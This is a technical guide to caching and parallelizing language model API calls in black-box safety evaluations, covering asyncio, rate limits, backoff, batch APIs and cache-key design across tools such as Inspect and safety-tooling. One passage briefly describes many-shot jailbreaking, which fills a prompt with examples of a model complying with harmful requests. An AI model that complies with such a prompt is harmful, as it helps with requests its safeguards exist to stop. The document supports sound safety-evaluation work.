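# Caching and parallelizing language model API calls in empirical safety research

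## What the method is, where the advice comes from, and which tool to start with

Caching and parallelizing API calls are two programming techniques for running experiments on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An API (application programming interface) lets a program send text to a model on a company's servers and receive text back. Each request and its reply make up one API call. Parallelizing calls means sending many requests without waiting for each reply before sending the next. Caching them means saving every reply on the researcher's disk and reading it from there when the program makes the same request again.

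Caching and parallelization are much older than language models. They matter to AI safety research because so many of its experiments are black-box, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs, not its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or internal activations. Researchers outside the large AI companies often can't study the strongest models any other way, because the companies don't release the weights. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told applicants to its 2026 Fellows Program, a funded research placement, that fellows would work mainly with external infrastructure such as open-source models and public APIs.

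### From prompt to plotted result

A typical study measures how often a model does something it should not, such as helping with a harmful request. The template repository safety-examples, of which EmilRyd's *distilled-alignment* is a copy, contains a small study of this kind, written as two scripts. The first script reads a file of harmful requests, sends each one to the model under test, and writes a new file with the same records plus a column for the reply. The second script passes every reply to a grader model from the HarmBench test set for harmful requests and adds a column for the grader's verdict. Both files are in JSON Lines format (jsonl), with one record per line. The researcher then loads the last file into pandas, Python's usual library for tables, computes the share of harmful replies, and plots it. Because neither script removes anything, the researcher can trace every point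 in the plot back to the prompts and replies and read them.

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and compliance the next time. One reply is weak evidence of how often the model complies with that prompt, so researchers draw several samples. The running example is a study with 1,000 prompts and 10 samples of each, or 10,000 API calls. Each call has a latency (the time from sending a request to receiving the full reply) of 6 seconds and uses 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that models read and write and that providers bill for. Calls to a grader would add to this total.

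In such a study, the researcher's computer sends a few kilobytes per request and then spends most of the time idle, waiting for the reply. Concurrency is the number of requests awaiting a reply at once. A simple loop, which sends each request only after the previous reply arrives, has a concurrency of one. Higher concurrency shortens the run until the program reaches the provider's rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens per minute.

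Money is the other limit, since providers charge for both input and output tokens and charge again when a program repeats a request. MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, budgeted $1,000 of computing per fellow per week in its ninth round and planned $2,000 for the tenth, according to a participant's *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*. The participant and a teammate asked for $3,000 more. A budget of that size covers many small studies but leaves little room to pay for the same replies several times.

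If a script keeps its replies in memory and writes them out only at the end, a dropped connection that crashes it late in the run loses every reply, and the researcher has to wait and pay for the same calls again. The same happens when a researcher stops the run halfway through to fix a mistake in the settings and wants to keep any replies that are still valid.

### What Hughes and Perez recommend

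Two forum posts give working advice for studies of this kind. The first, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024), is by Ethan Perez, who leads research projects at Anthropic and mentors MATS scholars. Perez lists what strong collaborators have in common and gives each criterion a rough weight. "Getting ideas to work quickly" receives 70%, of which 45 points are for speed of implementation and 25 for the ability to get things to work at all. Steering the project's direction receives 20%, and communication and other qualities share the rest. Perez describes a collaborator who does well on speed as someone who discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked.

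These weights describe what one supervisor looks for, not how much speed contributes to good research. Perez limits them to highly experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability (the study of a model's internals), and says they shift with a person's role on the project.

Perez recommends that researchers start in an ordinary chat window, sending 10 to 100 messages to various models, and thinks this kind of quick check can yield at least ten times as much information per hour as launching a large training run or set of API calls. For experiments that need a full run and are repeated often, Perez suggests a limit of about 16 hours, so that the run can go overnight and leave the day free for reading the results and preparing the next one. To shorten a run, a researcher can switch to a faster model, shorten the prompts, ask for shorter replies, or cut the test set. Perez considers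 1,000 examples "pretty safe" and would rarely go below 300. The running example is at the upper end of that range.

*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025), the second post, describes tools and habits for putting this attitude into practice. John Hughes, an independent researcher who works with Perez and came through MATS in 2023, wrote most of it. The post distinguishes two ways of working. In de-risk mode, the researcher wants to find out quickly whether an idea is worth pursuing, and works in a Python notebook (a document that mixes code with its output) with little documentation and no formal code review. Extended project mode is for work that has passed this test and now involves several people or a lot of computing. The team moves the code out of notebooks into scripts and modules, tests it, and reviews one another's changes, because a single bug can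 mean repeating days or weeks of runs.

Perez does about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. He first tried many-shot jailbreaking in a notebook of about 50 lines. This attack fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Moving to the second mode takes time, but it tends to expose errors, because people run notebook cells out of order and get results that the code as written would not produce.

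Hughes and Perez call asyncio, Python's built-in library for running many waiting tasks within a single thread, "very important to learn" because this research usually involves many concurrent API calls. For overnight experiments, they lean towards the batch APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic, which take many requests together and return the replies later at a lower price. They also recommend a response cache, the researcher's own store of model replies, so that a team can stop a run, change the concurrency settings and restart without losing progress.

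They list that last recommendation under extended project mode. A commenter on the post in effect disagreed, urging everyone to cache replies from the start because a caching wrapper takes only a few lines of code. The commenter seems right. Rigour is worth postponing when it takes days, but adding a cache takes minutes. Caching also helps in de-risk mode, where researchers constantly rerun the same notebook, often only to change a chart. It helps less when every rerun changes the prompts, because the cache then has no replies to reuse.

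All of this advice comes from Hughes and Perez's experience running many such projects. They report no comparison between teams that cached their replies and teams that did not. Some of the benefit follows from arithmetic, since reading a stored reply avoids paying for a new one. But nobody in this discussion has measured how much faster a whole project moves as a result.

### safety-tooling

Hughes and Perez released two code repositories with the post. Empirical alignment research had no standard templates, and they thought new researchers were probably losing time repeatedly working out the same code. The safety-tooling repository holds shared code for calling models, fine-tuning them (training an existing model further) and filling in prompt templates, and safety-examples shows that code in use. Both started as a pilot for scholars in the seventh MATS round mentored by Perez and others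 from Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

A project includes safety-tooling as a Git submodule, which is a repository placed inside another with its own separate history. Someone who fixes a bug in safety-tooling can share the fix with every other project that uses it. The outer project doesn't have to follow safety-tooling's rules, so a researcher can keep a messy notebook next to reviewed and tested code for the API calls.

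In May 2025 Hughes, Paleka and colleagues archived version 1.0.0 of *safety-research/safety-tooling* on Zenodo. The record lists 13 creators and every change up to that date. Many of the changes add support for more model providers, including Together, OpenRouter and DeepSeek, and for vLLM, a program for running open models on one's own hardware. Daniel Paleka added a common interface for batch APIs and the option to keep the cache in Redis, a fast database that several programs can share. Another contributor added a spending log that uses each model's own token counts.

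Many of the changes on the list are fixes. One corrected how the tool spaces out retries after an error from Anthropic's API, a later one handled malformed replies from OpenRouter, and another made the OpenAI and Anthropic code more robust to "various errors". Experienced people were using the tool every day when these faults appeared. Someone who writes the same functions from scratch will probably run into several of them, which is the main reason to start with code that others have already run.

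### Choosing among the tools

The smallest alternative is a custom wrapper function that checks for a saved reply to each request and calls the provider only if there is none. The commenter who recommended this saves each reply in its own file, and more generally advises researchers to minimize their use of libraries they don't understand. A wrapper is enough to begin with for a study of one model from one provider. It becomes less attractive as the study's needs grow, because retries, rate limits, additional providers and cost tracking all require more code to write and test.

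James Chua, a safety researcher, publishes a middle option called latteries. He describes it in *James' API LLM evaluations cookbook library* as a library and "Not a framework". A framework runs an experiment that the researcher has defined in the framework's format, whereas a library only provides functions that an ordinary script can call. Chua says 99% of the logic he uses is in one file, which others can copy into their projects. The file handles caching, retries, parallel calls and several providers. One of his examples sends fifty multiplication questions, with at most ten in progress at once.

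Chua's workflow also centres on the cache. Whenever he wants a new chart or a different calculation, he reruns the whole script, and the replies come from disk as long as the prompts and model settings are the same. Hughes and Perez find pandas essential for most data processing, while Chua uses it only to calculate the final metrics, because neither a colleague nor a coding agent can tell from the code what a pandas table contains.

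LiteLLM gives a program one interface to OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini, Hugging Face and other providers. It comes as a Python package or as a proxy, which is a server between the researchers and the providers. Hughes and Perez think it is well worth using for a paper that will compare many models, and they suggest it to people who don't want to use safety-tooling or Inspect. The proxy is also useful to organisations. For example, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, runs one for its users, and its guide *How to Use LiteLLM for Inference* explains how they can list the available models and check their remaining API budget.

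Inspect is the largest of these tools. It is an evaluation framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researcher defines a task, a way of solving it and a way of scoring the answers. UK AISI lists built-in support for more than 20 model providers, as well as models on local hardware. A UK AISI guide describes Inspect's cache of model replies, which has commands to list, prune and clear its contents. According to UK AISI's *Running Evals*, Inspect can also retry and resume whole sets of evaluations, split one task among several workers, and limit time, tokens and cost.

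Hughes and Perez speak highly of Inspect, although it competes with their own tool, safety-tooling. They write that Inspect does much of what safety-tooling does and a good deal more, including tool use and extensive grading by models. They especially like its log viewer, but caution that Inspect takes time to learn.

For a first study with single-turn prompts, Chua's file is probably the best place to start, since it already has the parts that a home-made wrapper soon needs and is still short enough for a newcomer to read in full. Inspect takes longer to learn, but it is worth the time when the study involves agents, meaning models that act over many steps with tools, or when other groups will want to rerun the evaluation. A team that also fine-tunes models, or already has colleagues who use safety-tooling, has the most reason to choose it. LiteLLM isn't necessary until the study needs a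 second or third provider.

### When a coding agent writes the code

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, have changed this choice since 2025. In 2025, Hughes and Perez already considered AI coding assistance essential, but they found the agent Devin, which cost 500 dollars a month, unreliable. It got stuck on a routine formatting check because it used the wrong version of Python. Devin still contributed several changes to safety-tooling, including tests for the code that calls the models, according to the release record of Hughes and colleagues.

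By late 2026, a researcher can describe an experiment, leave an agent to run it, and come back to a written result. An agent can write a caching wrapper in minutes, so saving typing is no longer much of a reason to adopt a shared tool. Checking the agent's work now takes more of the researcher's time than writing the code would. A wrapper that looks correct can return the wrong stored reply without an error message, and the resulting chart will look normal. The researcher has less to check if the code has a public history of use and repair, or if it is a single file that a person can read in full. With a fixed library, the researcher also doesn't have to explain the same conventions to the agent at the start of every session.

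The toolmakers now provide resources for agents. Chua supplies example scripts for agents to build on, covering evaluations, charts and fine-tuning. Inspect has a plugin, inspect-skills, with instructions for agents on starting evaluations in the background and catching stalls and errors early. UK AISI also points to a separate package, Inspect Steward, for agents to oversee evaluations while they run.

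Agents also make a cache more valuable, because they debug by running a script, reading the error and running it again, perhaps dozens of times in an afternoon. Without stored replies, each attempt sends the same requests and adds to the bill. A spending limit is sensible for the same reason, particularly if nobody is watching the run. The researcher can test an agent's cache without studying its code by stopping a small run halfway, restarting it, and checking the provider's usage log to see whether only the missing calls were sent.

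## Sending many requests at once within the provider's limits

In the running example, a plain loop takes 10,000 × 6 seconds, or 16 hours and 40 minutes. The sketch below shows that loop and two faster versions that use asyncio. It assumes an asynchronous function `ask`, which sends one prompt to the model and returns the reply.

```python
import asyncio

# One at a time
replies = []
for p in prompts:
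    replies.append(await ask(p))

# All at once
replies = await asyncio.gather(*[ask(p) for p in prompts])

# At most 50 at once
gate = asyncio.Semaphore(50)

async def ask_capped(p):
    async with gate:
        return await ask(p)

replies = await asyncio.gather(*[ask_capped(p) for p in prompts])
```

The asyncio event loop runs one task at a time. When a task reaches an `await` and has to wait for a reply, the event loop switches to another task. Awaiting each call in a for loop gives the event loop no other task to switch to, so the calls run one by one. `asyncio.gather` starts every call as a separate task, so the second request goes out while the first is still waiting. It returns the replies in the same order as the prompts. A commenter under the post by Hughes and Perez lists `await` in a for loop as a common mistake and says to always use `gather` for model calls.

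With 10,000 prompts, `gather` alone would try to send 10,000 requests at once. The semaphore, a counter that limits how many tasks can proceed at the same time, prevents this. Each task takes one of its 50 places before calling the model and gives it back when the reply arrives. By default, if a call raises an error that `ask` doesn't catch, `gather` raises that error instead of returning the list of replies. It is safer for `ask` to catch its own errors and return a record of the failure.

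### Blocking calls and threads

The event loop can only switch tasks at an `await`. The popular Python package `requests` doesn't use `await`, so a program that makes a six-second call with it can do nothing else during that time. If every call uses `requests`, the run takes as long as the plain loop, even with `gather`. For this reason, UK AISI's *Parallelism* tells people who write evaluations in Inspect to use the asynchronous interface of another package, `httpx`.

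Heavy computation between calls has a similar effect. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* describes evaluations in which it blocks the event loop for several seconds. If the deadline for opening a connection passes during the pause, the program reports that the connection failed, even though the operating system had already opened it. Inspect therefore allows 60 seconds to connect, while most providers' packages allow 5.

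Threads also avoid the problem, because the operating system switches between them and a blocking call holds up only its own thread. One commenter under the Hughes and Perez post, who had plenty of experience with asyncio, saw no reason to use it for API calls. The commenter said that Python's `ThreadPoolExecutor`, which runs ordinary functions in a fixed number of threads, worked as well and needed no `await` or event loop.

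Another user, who wanted many thousands of batch API calls waiting in one program, had recently moved from threads to asyncio. Batch calls can take hours to return, and at some point the thread pool had failed with the message "can't start a new thread". The user never found out which limit it had hit. A third commenter explained that the operating system takes some time to start each thread and switch between threads, while asyncio tasks have so little overhead that a program can run tens of thousands of them.

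A thread pool is fine for 50 or 100 calls at a time, and it's easier to use with existing code that blocks. Asyncio is better for runs with thousands of calls waiting, and a researcher who expects to do those eventually may as well learn it from the start.

### How many requests to have in flight

The right concurrency follows from a short formula, known in queueing theory as Little's law:

concurrency = request rate × latency

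If a program sends 10 requests per second and each takes 6 seconds, 60 requests are in flight at any moment. The formula also explains the thread pool's problem, since with a latency of one hour, even one request per second means 3,600 requests in flight.

With 100 calls in flight, each taking 6 seconds, the running example completes 1,000 calls per minute and finishes in 10 minutes. At 800 tokens per call, it needs rate limits of at least 1,000 requests and 800,000 tokens per minute. If the provider allows only 400,000 tokens per minute, the program is limited to 500 calls per minute and the run takes 20 minutes. Since each call takes 0.1 minutes, sustaining that rate requires 500 × 0.1 = 50 calls in flight. Raising the number to 100 would produce errors without shortening the run.

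Providers count tokens differently, which can greatly change how many calls fit in a minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate caps for input and output. In November 2026, the lowest standard tier allowed 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens per minute for the Claude Fable 5 models. At 300 output tokens per reply, the output cap allows only 333 calls per minute, so the example would take 30 minutes with about 33 calls in flight. Claude Opus 5.5 had an output cap of 400,000 tokens per minute in the same tier, enough for 1,333 calls.

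OpenAI counts each request against the token limit as its estimated length or its `max_tokens` setting, whichever is larger. `max_tokens` is the longest reply allowed. A researcher who sets it to 4,000 to be safe uses up 4,000 tokens of the limit with every call, although the replies average 300. Under a limit of 400,000 tokens per minute, that allows 100 calls per minute, and the example takes 100 minutes instead of 20. Anthropic ignores `max_tokens` when it counts output, so a high value doesn't use up more of its limit.

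OpenAI and Anthropic apply their limits to a whole organization, so colleagues who run experiments at the same time share one allowance. OpenAI also sets limits per project, and Anthropic lets an organization set lower caps for each workspace so that one person's overnight run can't use up everyone's share.

### Even spacing

The simplest way to stay under a request limit is to send requests at regular intervals. *Prompto* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that does this. For a limit of 50 requests per minute, prompto sends one every 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 seconds, whether or not earlier replies have arrived. A prompt that fails goes to the back of the queue, and prompto retries it up to a maximum number of attempts.

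Chan and colleagues timed prompto against a one-at-a-time loop on 100 prompts. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the time fell from 126.31 seconds to 13.92, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash from 163.49 to 14.09. They had set prompto to 500 requests per minute, and at that rate it takes 12 seconds just to send 100 prompts. The nine- and twelvefold speedups therefore mostly reflect the rate they chose, and a higher limit would have allowed larger ones. The third test used Llama 3 on a laptop through Ollama, which answered the prompts one after another, so the time barely changed (271.45 seconds to 268.59).

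Prompto can also keep a separate queue for each provider or model, all within one thread. The Alan Turing Institute's *Specifying rate limits* warns that if a researcher misspells a provider's name in the settings file, that queue uses the default rate. The default is 10 requests per minute unless the researcher has changed it, and at that rate the running example would again take 16 hours and 40 minutes.

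Spacing requests evenly limits how many are sent per minute but not how long they are, so a run of long prompts can still exceed a token limit. It also doesn't cap concurrency. If the provider slows down and latency rises from 6 seconds to 60, a program that sends 500 requests per minute will have 500 in flight instead of 50. A semaphore caps the number in flight but lets the request rate rise when replies come back faster than usual, so it makes sense to use both.

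### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its limits with the token bucket algorithm, and a researcher's program can run the same algorithm to stay within them. The tokens in its name are units of allowance, which drip into a bucket at a steady rate until it is full. Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, gives a version with two buckets, one for requests and one for text tokens. Before each call, the program takes these steps:

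1. Work out how much time has passed since the last update, and add that much allowance to each bucket, up to its capacity.
2. Check that the request bucket holds at least 1 and the text bucket holds at least the estimated length of the prompt and reply.
3. If either bucket is short, calculate how long it will take to refill, and wait for the longer of the two times.
4. Subtract the request from both buckets and send it.

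Under a limit of 400,000 tokens per minute, the text bucket gains about 6,667 tokens per second. If it holds 200 tokens when the program is ready to send an 800-token call, the program waits 0.09 seconds for the other 600.

In Mitra's version, both buckets start full with a whole minute's allowance. In the example, the program could send 500 requests immediately and nearly 500 more during the first minute as the bucket refills. The provider may not accept such a burst. Anthropic notes that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second. A smaller bucket or a semaphore around the calls solves this.

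OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic may grow. A program that increases its traffic too suddenly can receive a `slow_down` error even if it is within its request and token limits. As a rule of thumb, once traffic reaches 1 million input tokens per minute, OpenAI advises raising it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. The running example peaks at 500,000 input tokens per minute, which is below that threshold.

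### Retries with exponential backoff

Some requests will fail even in a well-designed program. When a request exceeds a rate limit, the provider returns a 429 error, often with a `retry-after` header giving the number of seconds to wait. Retrying immediately makes the problem worse, because OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit too. OpenAI advises waiting at least the time given in the header, plus a small random delay so that many failed calls are not all retried at the same moment. If there is no header, the program should use exponential backoff, waiting longer after each failed attempt.

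Inspect waits 3 seconds before the first retry and doubles the wait each time, so the tenth wait lasts about 25 minutes and the first ten add up to 51 minutes. After that, each wait is 30 minutes, and by default Inspect retries indefinitely. A few prompts that repeatedly fail can therefore keep a run open long after the rest have finished. The options `--max-retries` and `--timeout` limit the retrying.

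Retries can also multiply. According to UK AISI, the official OpenAI and Anthropic packages each retry twice by default, so one call can send three requests. If the researcher's own code makes up to six attempts, a single prompt can produce 18 requests, all counting towards the limit. OpenAI recommends switching off the package's retries or including them in the total.

When an organization reaches its monthly spending cap, Anthropic returns the same 429 code as for a rate limit, but without a `retry-after` header. Every retry then fails until the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap, so a program should stop when it finds the code `enforced_spend_limit_reached` in the error details. The cap on the lowest standard tier is $500, which a team running several studies a month could easily reach.

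### Letting the program find the limit

All of these methods need numbers that the researcher may not know, and latency changes during the day. Adaptive control adjusts the concurrency in response to errors, and Inspect now uses it by default, with a ceiling of 100 requests in flight per model. The limit starts at 20 and doubles until the first rate-limit error. After that, each error can cut the limit to 80% of its current value, but Inspect waits 15 seconds before cutting again because one overload usually produces a burst of errors. When a round of requests finishes cleanly, the limit grows by 5%.

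In the running example with 400,000 tokens per minute, the right concurrency limit is 50. Inspect would raise its limit from 20 to 40 to 80, run into errors, and cut it to 64. If the errors continued, it would cut the limit to about 51 and perhaps 41 at 15-second intervals, then raise it by about two at a time until the next error. The limit would stay between 40 and the low 50s for most of the run, without anyone having to calculate it.

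Server errors (codes 500 and above), timeouts and dropped connections do not lower the limit. UK AISI reasons that these failures are usually unrelated to how many requests the researcher is sending, and that sending fewer won't end an outage. If every such error lowered the limit, a short outage would keep the run slow long after the provider had recovered. Inspect only pauses the limit's growth, by not counting calls that succeeded after a retry.

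The open-source testing tool Promptfoo reacts more strongly. According to its *Rate Limits*, it halves the concurrency after a rate-limit error and adds 1 after a sustained run of successes. It also slows down in advance when the provider's headers show less than 10% of the allowance remaining. From 80, Promptfoo would drop to 40 and then need ten increases to reach 50. Halving produces fewer errors when the limit is unpredictable but wastes more capacity when it is stable. UK AISI also suggests halving for volatile limits, and Inspect has a setting for it. For most studies, the difference in running time will be minutes at most.

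### A throughput test with several workers

Mitra built Spark-LLM-Eval for datasets of hundreds of thousands of examples. It uses Apache Spark, which divides data processing among worker processes, and gives each worker an equal share of the rate limit. In a test with GPT-4o and a limit of 10,000 requests per minute, throughput rose with the number of workers until it levelled off at about eight. With eight workers and 100,000 examples, Mitra measured 9,800 examples per minute, so the limit left almost no room for more workers to increase throughput.

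Mitra also reports that the eight workers were 21 times faster than a one-at-a-time baseline, which processed 450 examples per minute. This baseline is hard to reconcile with the paper's median latency of about 340 milliseconds. At that latency, a program that waits for each reply can complete only about 176 calls per minute (60 ÷ 0.34). To reach 450, each call would have to take 133 milliseconds. With a baseline of 176, the speedup would be about 55-fold.

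Mitra gives a token limit of 2 million per minute, which at 9,800 examples per minute leaves about 204 tokens for each. Typical examples elsewhere in the paper use 550 to 700 tokens, so either the test examples were much shorter or one of the figures is wrong. The formula predicts the levelling-off near the request limit, but the exact speedup isn't reliable.

The formula also suggests that the test didn't need eight workers. At 9,800 calls per minute and a latency of 0.36 seconds, only about 59 calls are in flight on average, and one asyncio program can manage that many. Splitting a limit among workers can also waste capacity, as Mitra acknowledges, because a worker with little to do leaves part of its share unused while others wait. The same happens when several scripts split one account's limit, and if each is set to use the full limit, together they will exceed it.

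### When to use a batch API

A batch API lets the provider schedule the requests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic charge half the normal price for it. Anthropic's *Batch processing* states that most batches finish within an hour. Requests still unprocessed after 24 hours expire, and the researcher does not pay for them. OpenAI's *Batch API* also has a 24-hour window and often finishes sooner. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch and OpenAI up to 50,000, so the running example fits easily into either. Both companies limit batches separately from ordinary calls, so running a batch does not use up the normal allowance.

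The table gives the cost of the running example's 5 million input and 3 million output tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the batch rate at half the standard rate. The GPT-6 figures come from OpenAI's price list from late September 2026, and the Claude figures come from Anthropic's batch prices in December.

| Model | Ordinary calls | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $200 | $100 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $40 | $20 |
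| GPT-6 Luna | $2 | $1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $160 | $80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $80 | $40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $40 | $20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $2 | $1 |

For the cheapest models, saving a dollar isn't worth waiting an hour for results that ordinary calls would deliver in 20 minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, a batch saves $100 per run, and the wait doesn't matter if the batch runs overnight. Batches suit large, finished designs in which no request depends on another's reply. They work poorly for debugging and for multi-turn conversations, where each turn would need a new batch. A study with a grader needs two batches in sequence and could take two days in the worst case.

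Replies may come back in a different order from the requests. The provider returns each request's `custom_id` with its reply, and the researcher should use only this ID to match them. An ID such as `p0417-s03`, for the third sample of prompt 417, makes it easy to see which samples are missing. Anthropic recommends sending one request through the ordinary API first, to catch formatting mistakes before submitting thousands of similar requests.

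### Signs of bad settings

A commenter on the Hughes and Perez post advises estimating a run's speed and cost beforehand and checking the estimate against a progress bar soon after the run starts. In the running example with 50 calls at once, the bar should advance by about 500 calls per minute. If it advances by only 10 per minute, the calls are running one at a time, probably because of an `await` in a for loop or a blocking call.

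A progress bar that starts at the right speed and then stalls usually means that many calls are in long backoff waits. Repeated 429 errors will appear in the log, and lowering the concurrency fixes the problem, even though the run already seems slow. Promptfoo records each of these errors as `ratelimit:hit` in its debug log, and `inspect trace http --failed` lists the failed requests in an Inspect run. Occasional errors are normal under adaptive control, which uses them to find the limit. If Inspect stays at its concurrency ceiling and never cuts back, the provider would probably accept more requests, and UK AISI advises raising the ceiling until a few errors appear.

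## Storing every reply so that a run can be stopped and resumed

A response cache keeps each reply under a cache key, an identifier that the program computes from the request. A cached call has five steps:

1. Serialize the request, which means writing the model name, messages and settings as one string of text, always in the same order.
2. Hash the string. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short code, and in practice two different texts never produce the same code. The code is the key.
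3. Look for a stored reply under that key and return it if there is one.
4. Otherwise, call the API.
5. Write the reply to disk as soon as it arrives, then return it.

The sketch below stores each reply in its own file, as a commenter on the Hughes and Perez post advises. It assumes a function `call_api` that applies the concurrency limit, retries failed attempts, returns the reply as a dictionary, and raises an exception if every attempt fails.

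```python
import asyncio, hashlib, json, os
from collections import defaultdict
from pathlib import Path

CACHE = Path("cache")
CACHE.mkdir(exist_ok=True)
locks = defaultdict(asyncio.Lock)

def make_key(request, sample):
    text = json.dumps([request, sample], sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

async def cached_call(request, sample):
    key = make_key(request, sample)
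    path = CACHE / f"{key}.json"
    async with locks[key]:
        if path.exists():
            return json.loads(path.read_text())["reply"]
        reply = await call_api(request)
        record = {"request": request, "sample": sample, "reply": reply}
        tmp = path.with_suffix(".tmp")
        tmp.write_text(json.dumps(record))
        os.replace(tmp, path)
        return reply
```

The sample number in the key keeps ten samples of one prompt from sharing a single stored reply. The program writes each reply to a temporary file and then renames it, so that a crash during writing doesn't leave a partial file under a valid key. Each file also contains the request, so a researcher can open it and see which prompt produced the reply.

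### What a cache saves

At assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the running example costs $60 ($15 for input and $45 for output), or 0.6 cents per call. Suppose the researcher kills the run after 7,000 calls to change the concurrency setting. With a cache, the restarted run sends the 3,000 missing calls and costs $18. Without one, it sends all 10,000 again for another $60, and the study costs $102 instead of $60. The cache won't contain replies to calls that were in flight when the program stopped, so those calls must be repeated. With 50 in flight, that costs at most 30 cents.

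Over a whole project, stored replies may save more through re-analysis than through recovery from crashes. Mitra tested this with 50,000 examples and three later changes to the metrics. The first run cost $127.50 and took 5.1 minutes. Each change then took 23 to 25 seconds and needed no API calls, so the total time was 6.4 minutes and the cost did not rise. Mitra gives $510 and 20.4 minutes for the same work without a cache. These are exactly four times the first run's figures, so they were probably calculated rather than measured.

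The 75% saving in cost depends on the number of re-analyses. If a researcher re-analyses the replies *n* times, the cache saves *n*/(*n* + 1) of the cost. It saves half with one re-analysis and 90% with nine, but nothing in a study that runs once without interruption. A re-analysis is free only if the new metric doesn't call a model. Rewording a grader's instructions changes every grader request, so the researcher pays for all the grading again, although the replies under evaluation still come from disk.

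Software tests benefit even more, because developers run them many times a day. *Cachy* (Tommy, 2025) describes a tool from the company AnswerAI that adds a cache to `httpx`, the package the OpenAI and Anthropic libraries use to send requests. One project's tests went from two minutes to about two seconds. Caches rarely take up enough disk space to be a problem. Mitra's 50,000 examples took up about 180 megabytes after compression, and at that rate the running example would need 36 megabytes.

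### What the key must contain

UK AISI's *Caching* gives the contents of Inspect's key. Besides a sample number, it includes:

- the model name and base URL (the address of the server)
- the full message history
- the generation settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are
- the tools available to the model, and the setting that controls whether it must use one

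The base URL matters because two servers can offer different models under the same name.

If the key leaves out something that affects the reply, the program can return a stale reply, meaning one from a different request. Suppose the key covers only the user's message. The researcher runs the study, adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and runs it again. For every call, the program returns the stored reply from the first run. The second chart matches the first, and the researcher concludes that the system prompt has no effect. The only clue is that the second run's 10,000 calls finished in seconds and cost nothing.

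UW PLSE's *How To Work With LLMs Without Losing Your Mind* (2026), a post from a University of Washington research group, warns against using the prompt text alone as the cache key, because the reply also depends on the temperature, the system prompt, and the sampling settings `top_k` and `top_p`, which limit the words a model can choose from. Mitra hashes the prompt, model, provider, temperature and maximum reply length. That is enough if nothing else varies, but someone who reused this key in a study of `top_p` would get the same cached replies at every value.

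Hashing the whole request is safer than picking fields from it, because omitting a necessary field from the key puts false data into the results, while including an unnecessary one only causes some extra calls. The researcher can leave out things that cannot affect the reply, such as the API password, the timeout and the number of retries.

Some changes don't appear in the request. If a team retrains an open model and serves it from the same address under the same name, the requests are identical and the cache returns the old model's replies. Inspect lets researchers add named labels, called scopes, to the cache key, and a label with the training version would prevent this. In the sketch, adding a version field to the hashed text has the same effect.

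### Requests that change by accident

The opposite fault is a request that changes unintentionally. The program then misses the cache on every call, and the researcher pays again for replies already stored. Hughes and Perez connect caching with reproducibility because a script has to produce the same prompts each time, or the run starts from scratch.

A timestamp in the system prompt is the simplest cause of cache misses after a restart. Random choices can also cause them, so a script that shuffles the example answers in a prompt, or draws 1,000 prompts from a larger set, needs a fixed seed (the number that starts the random generator) to make the same choices on every run. A problem that is harder to spot comes from Python's built-in `hash` function, which gives different values for the same text each time Python starts. A cache that uses it for keys works within one notebook session but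 misses everything after a restart. The commenter who recommended one file per reply lists this among common mistakes and suggests the hash function MD5 instead. SHA-256 is equally stable. The order of a Python set of strings can also change between sessions, which changes any prompt that lists the set's members.

Small differences in formatting can also change the key. The sketch sorts the field names before hashing so that their order doesn't affect the key, but it still treats requests with temperatures of `1` and `1.0` as different.

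Some tools cache by run as well as by request, which makes accidental misses more expensive. Curator, a program for generating datasets with language models, stores each run in a directory named after a fingerprint. According to Bespoke Labs' *Automatic recovery and caching*, the fingerprint depends on the entire input dataset, the function that builds the prompts, the model and its settings, the response format, and whether the run uses batch mode. This works well for resuming an unchanged run, but adding a single prompt or switching to batch mode gives the run a new fingerprint. With a key for each request, the researcher who stopped after 7,000 calls could send the other 3,000 through a batch API for $9 instead of $18 and keep all the replies in one cache.

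Each request in a conversation contains all the messages so far, so changing one message prevents every later reply from being reused. In a study of 1,000 conversations with eight user messages each, editing the third message in each conversation leaves 2,000 of the 8,000 replies reusable. The other 6,000 calls are necessary because those replies depend on the edited message. Accidental changes cause unnecessary calls, and they are common when agents use tools. If the first tool result includes the current time or a random folder name, a rerun misses the cache from that point to the end.

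### Errors and truncated replies

A cache should never store a temporary error as a reply. If the program saves a rate-limit message under a request's key, every later run will read that message from disk instead of calling the model. The sketch avoids this because `call_api` raises an exception before the program writes the file. Tommy's published pseudocode for Cachy stores whatever the call returns without checking for errors, so anyone who copies it should add a check.

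Mitra separates errors worth retrying, such as rate limits and server failures, from those that are not, such as wrong passwords, invalid requests and violations of the provider's content policy. Spark-LLM-Eval marks examples with the second kind of error as failed. In a safety study, it is better to treat a content-policy block as an outcome, because these blocks probably happen most often on the most harmful prompts. If the researcher drops those prompts as failures, the results describe mainly the milder ones.

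If the connection drops halfway through a reply, the program should discard the fragment and try again. If a reply stops because it reached the `max_tokens` limit, the model was working normally, so the program should save the text with the provider's stop reason. The analysis should then count the reply as unfinished.

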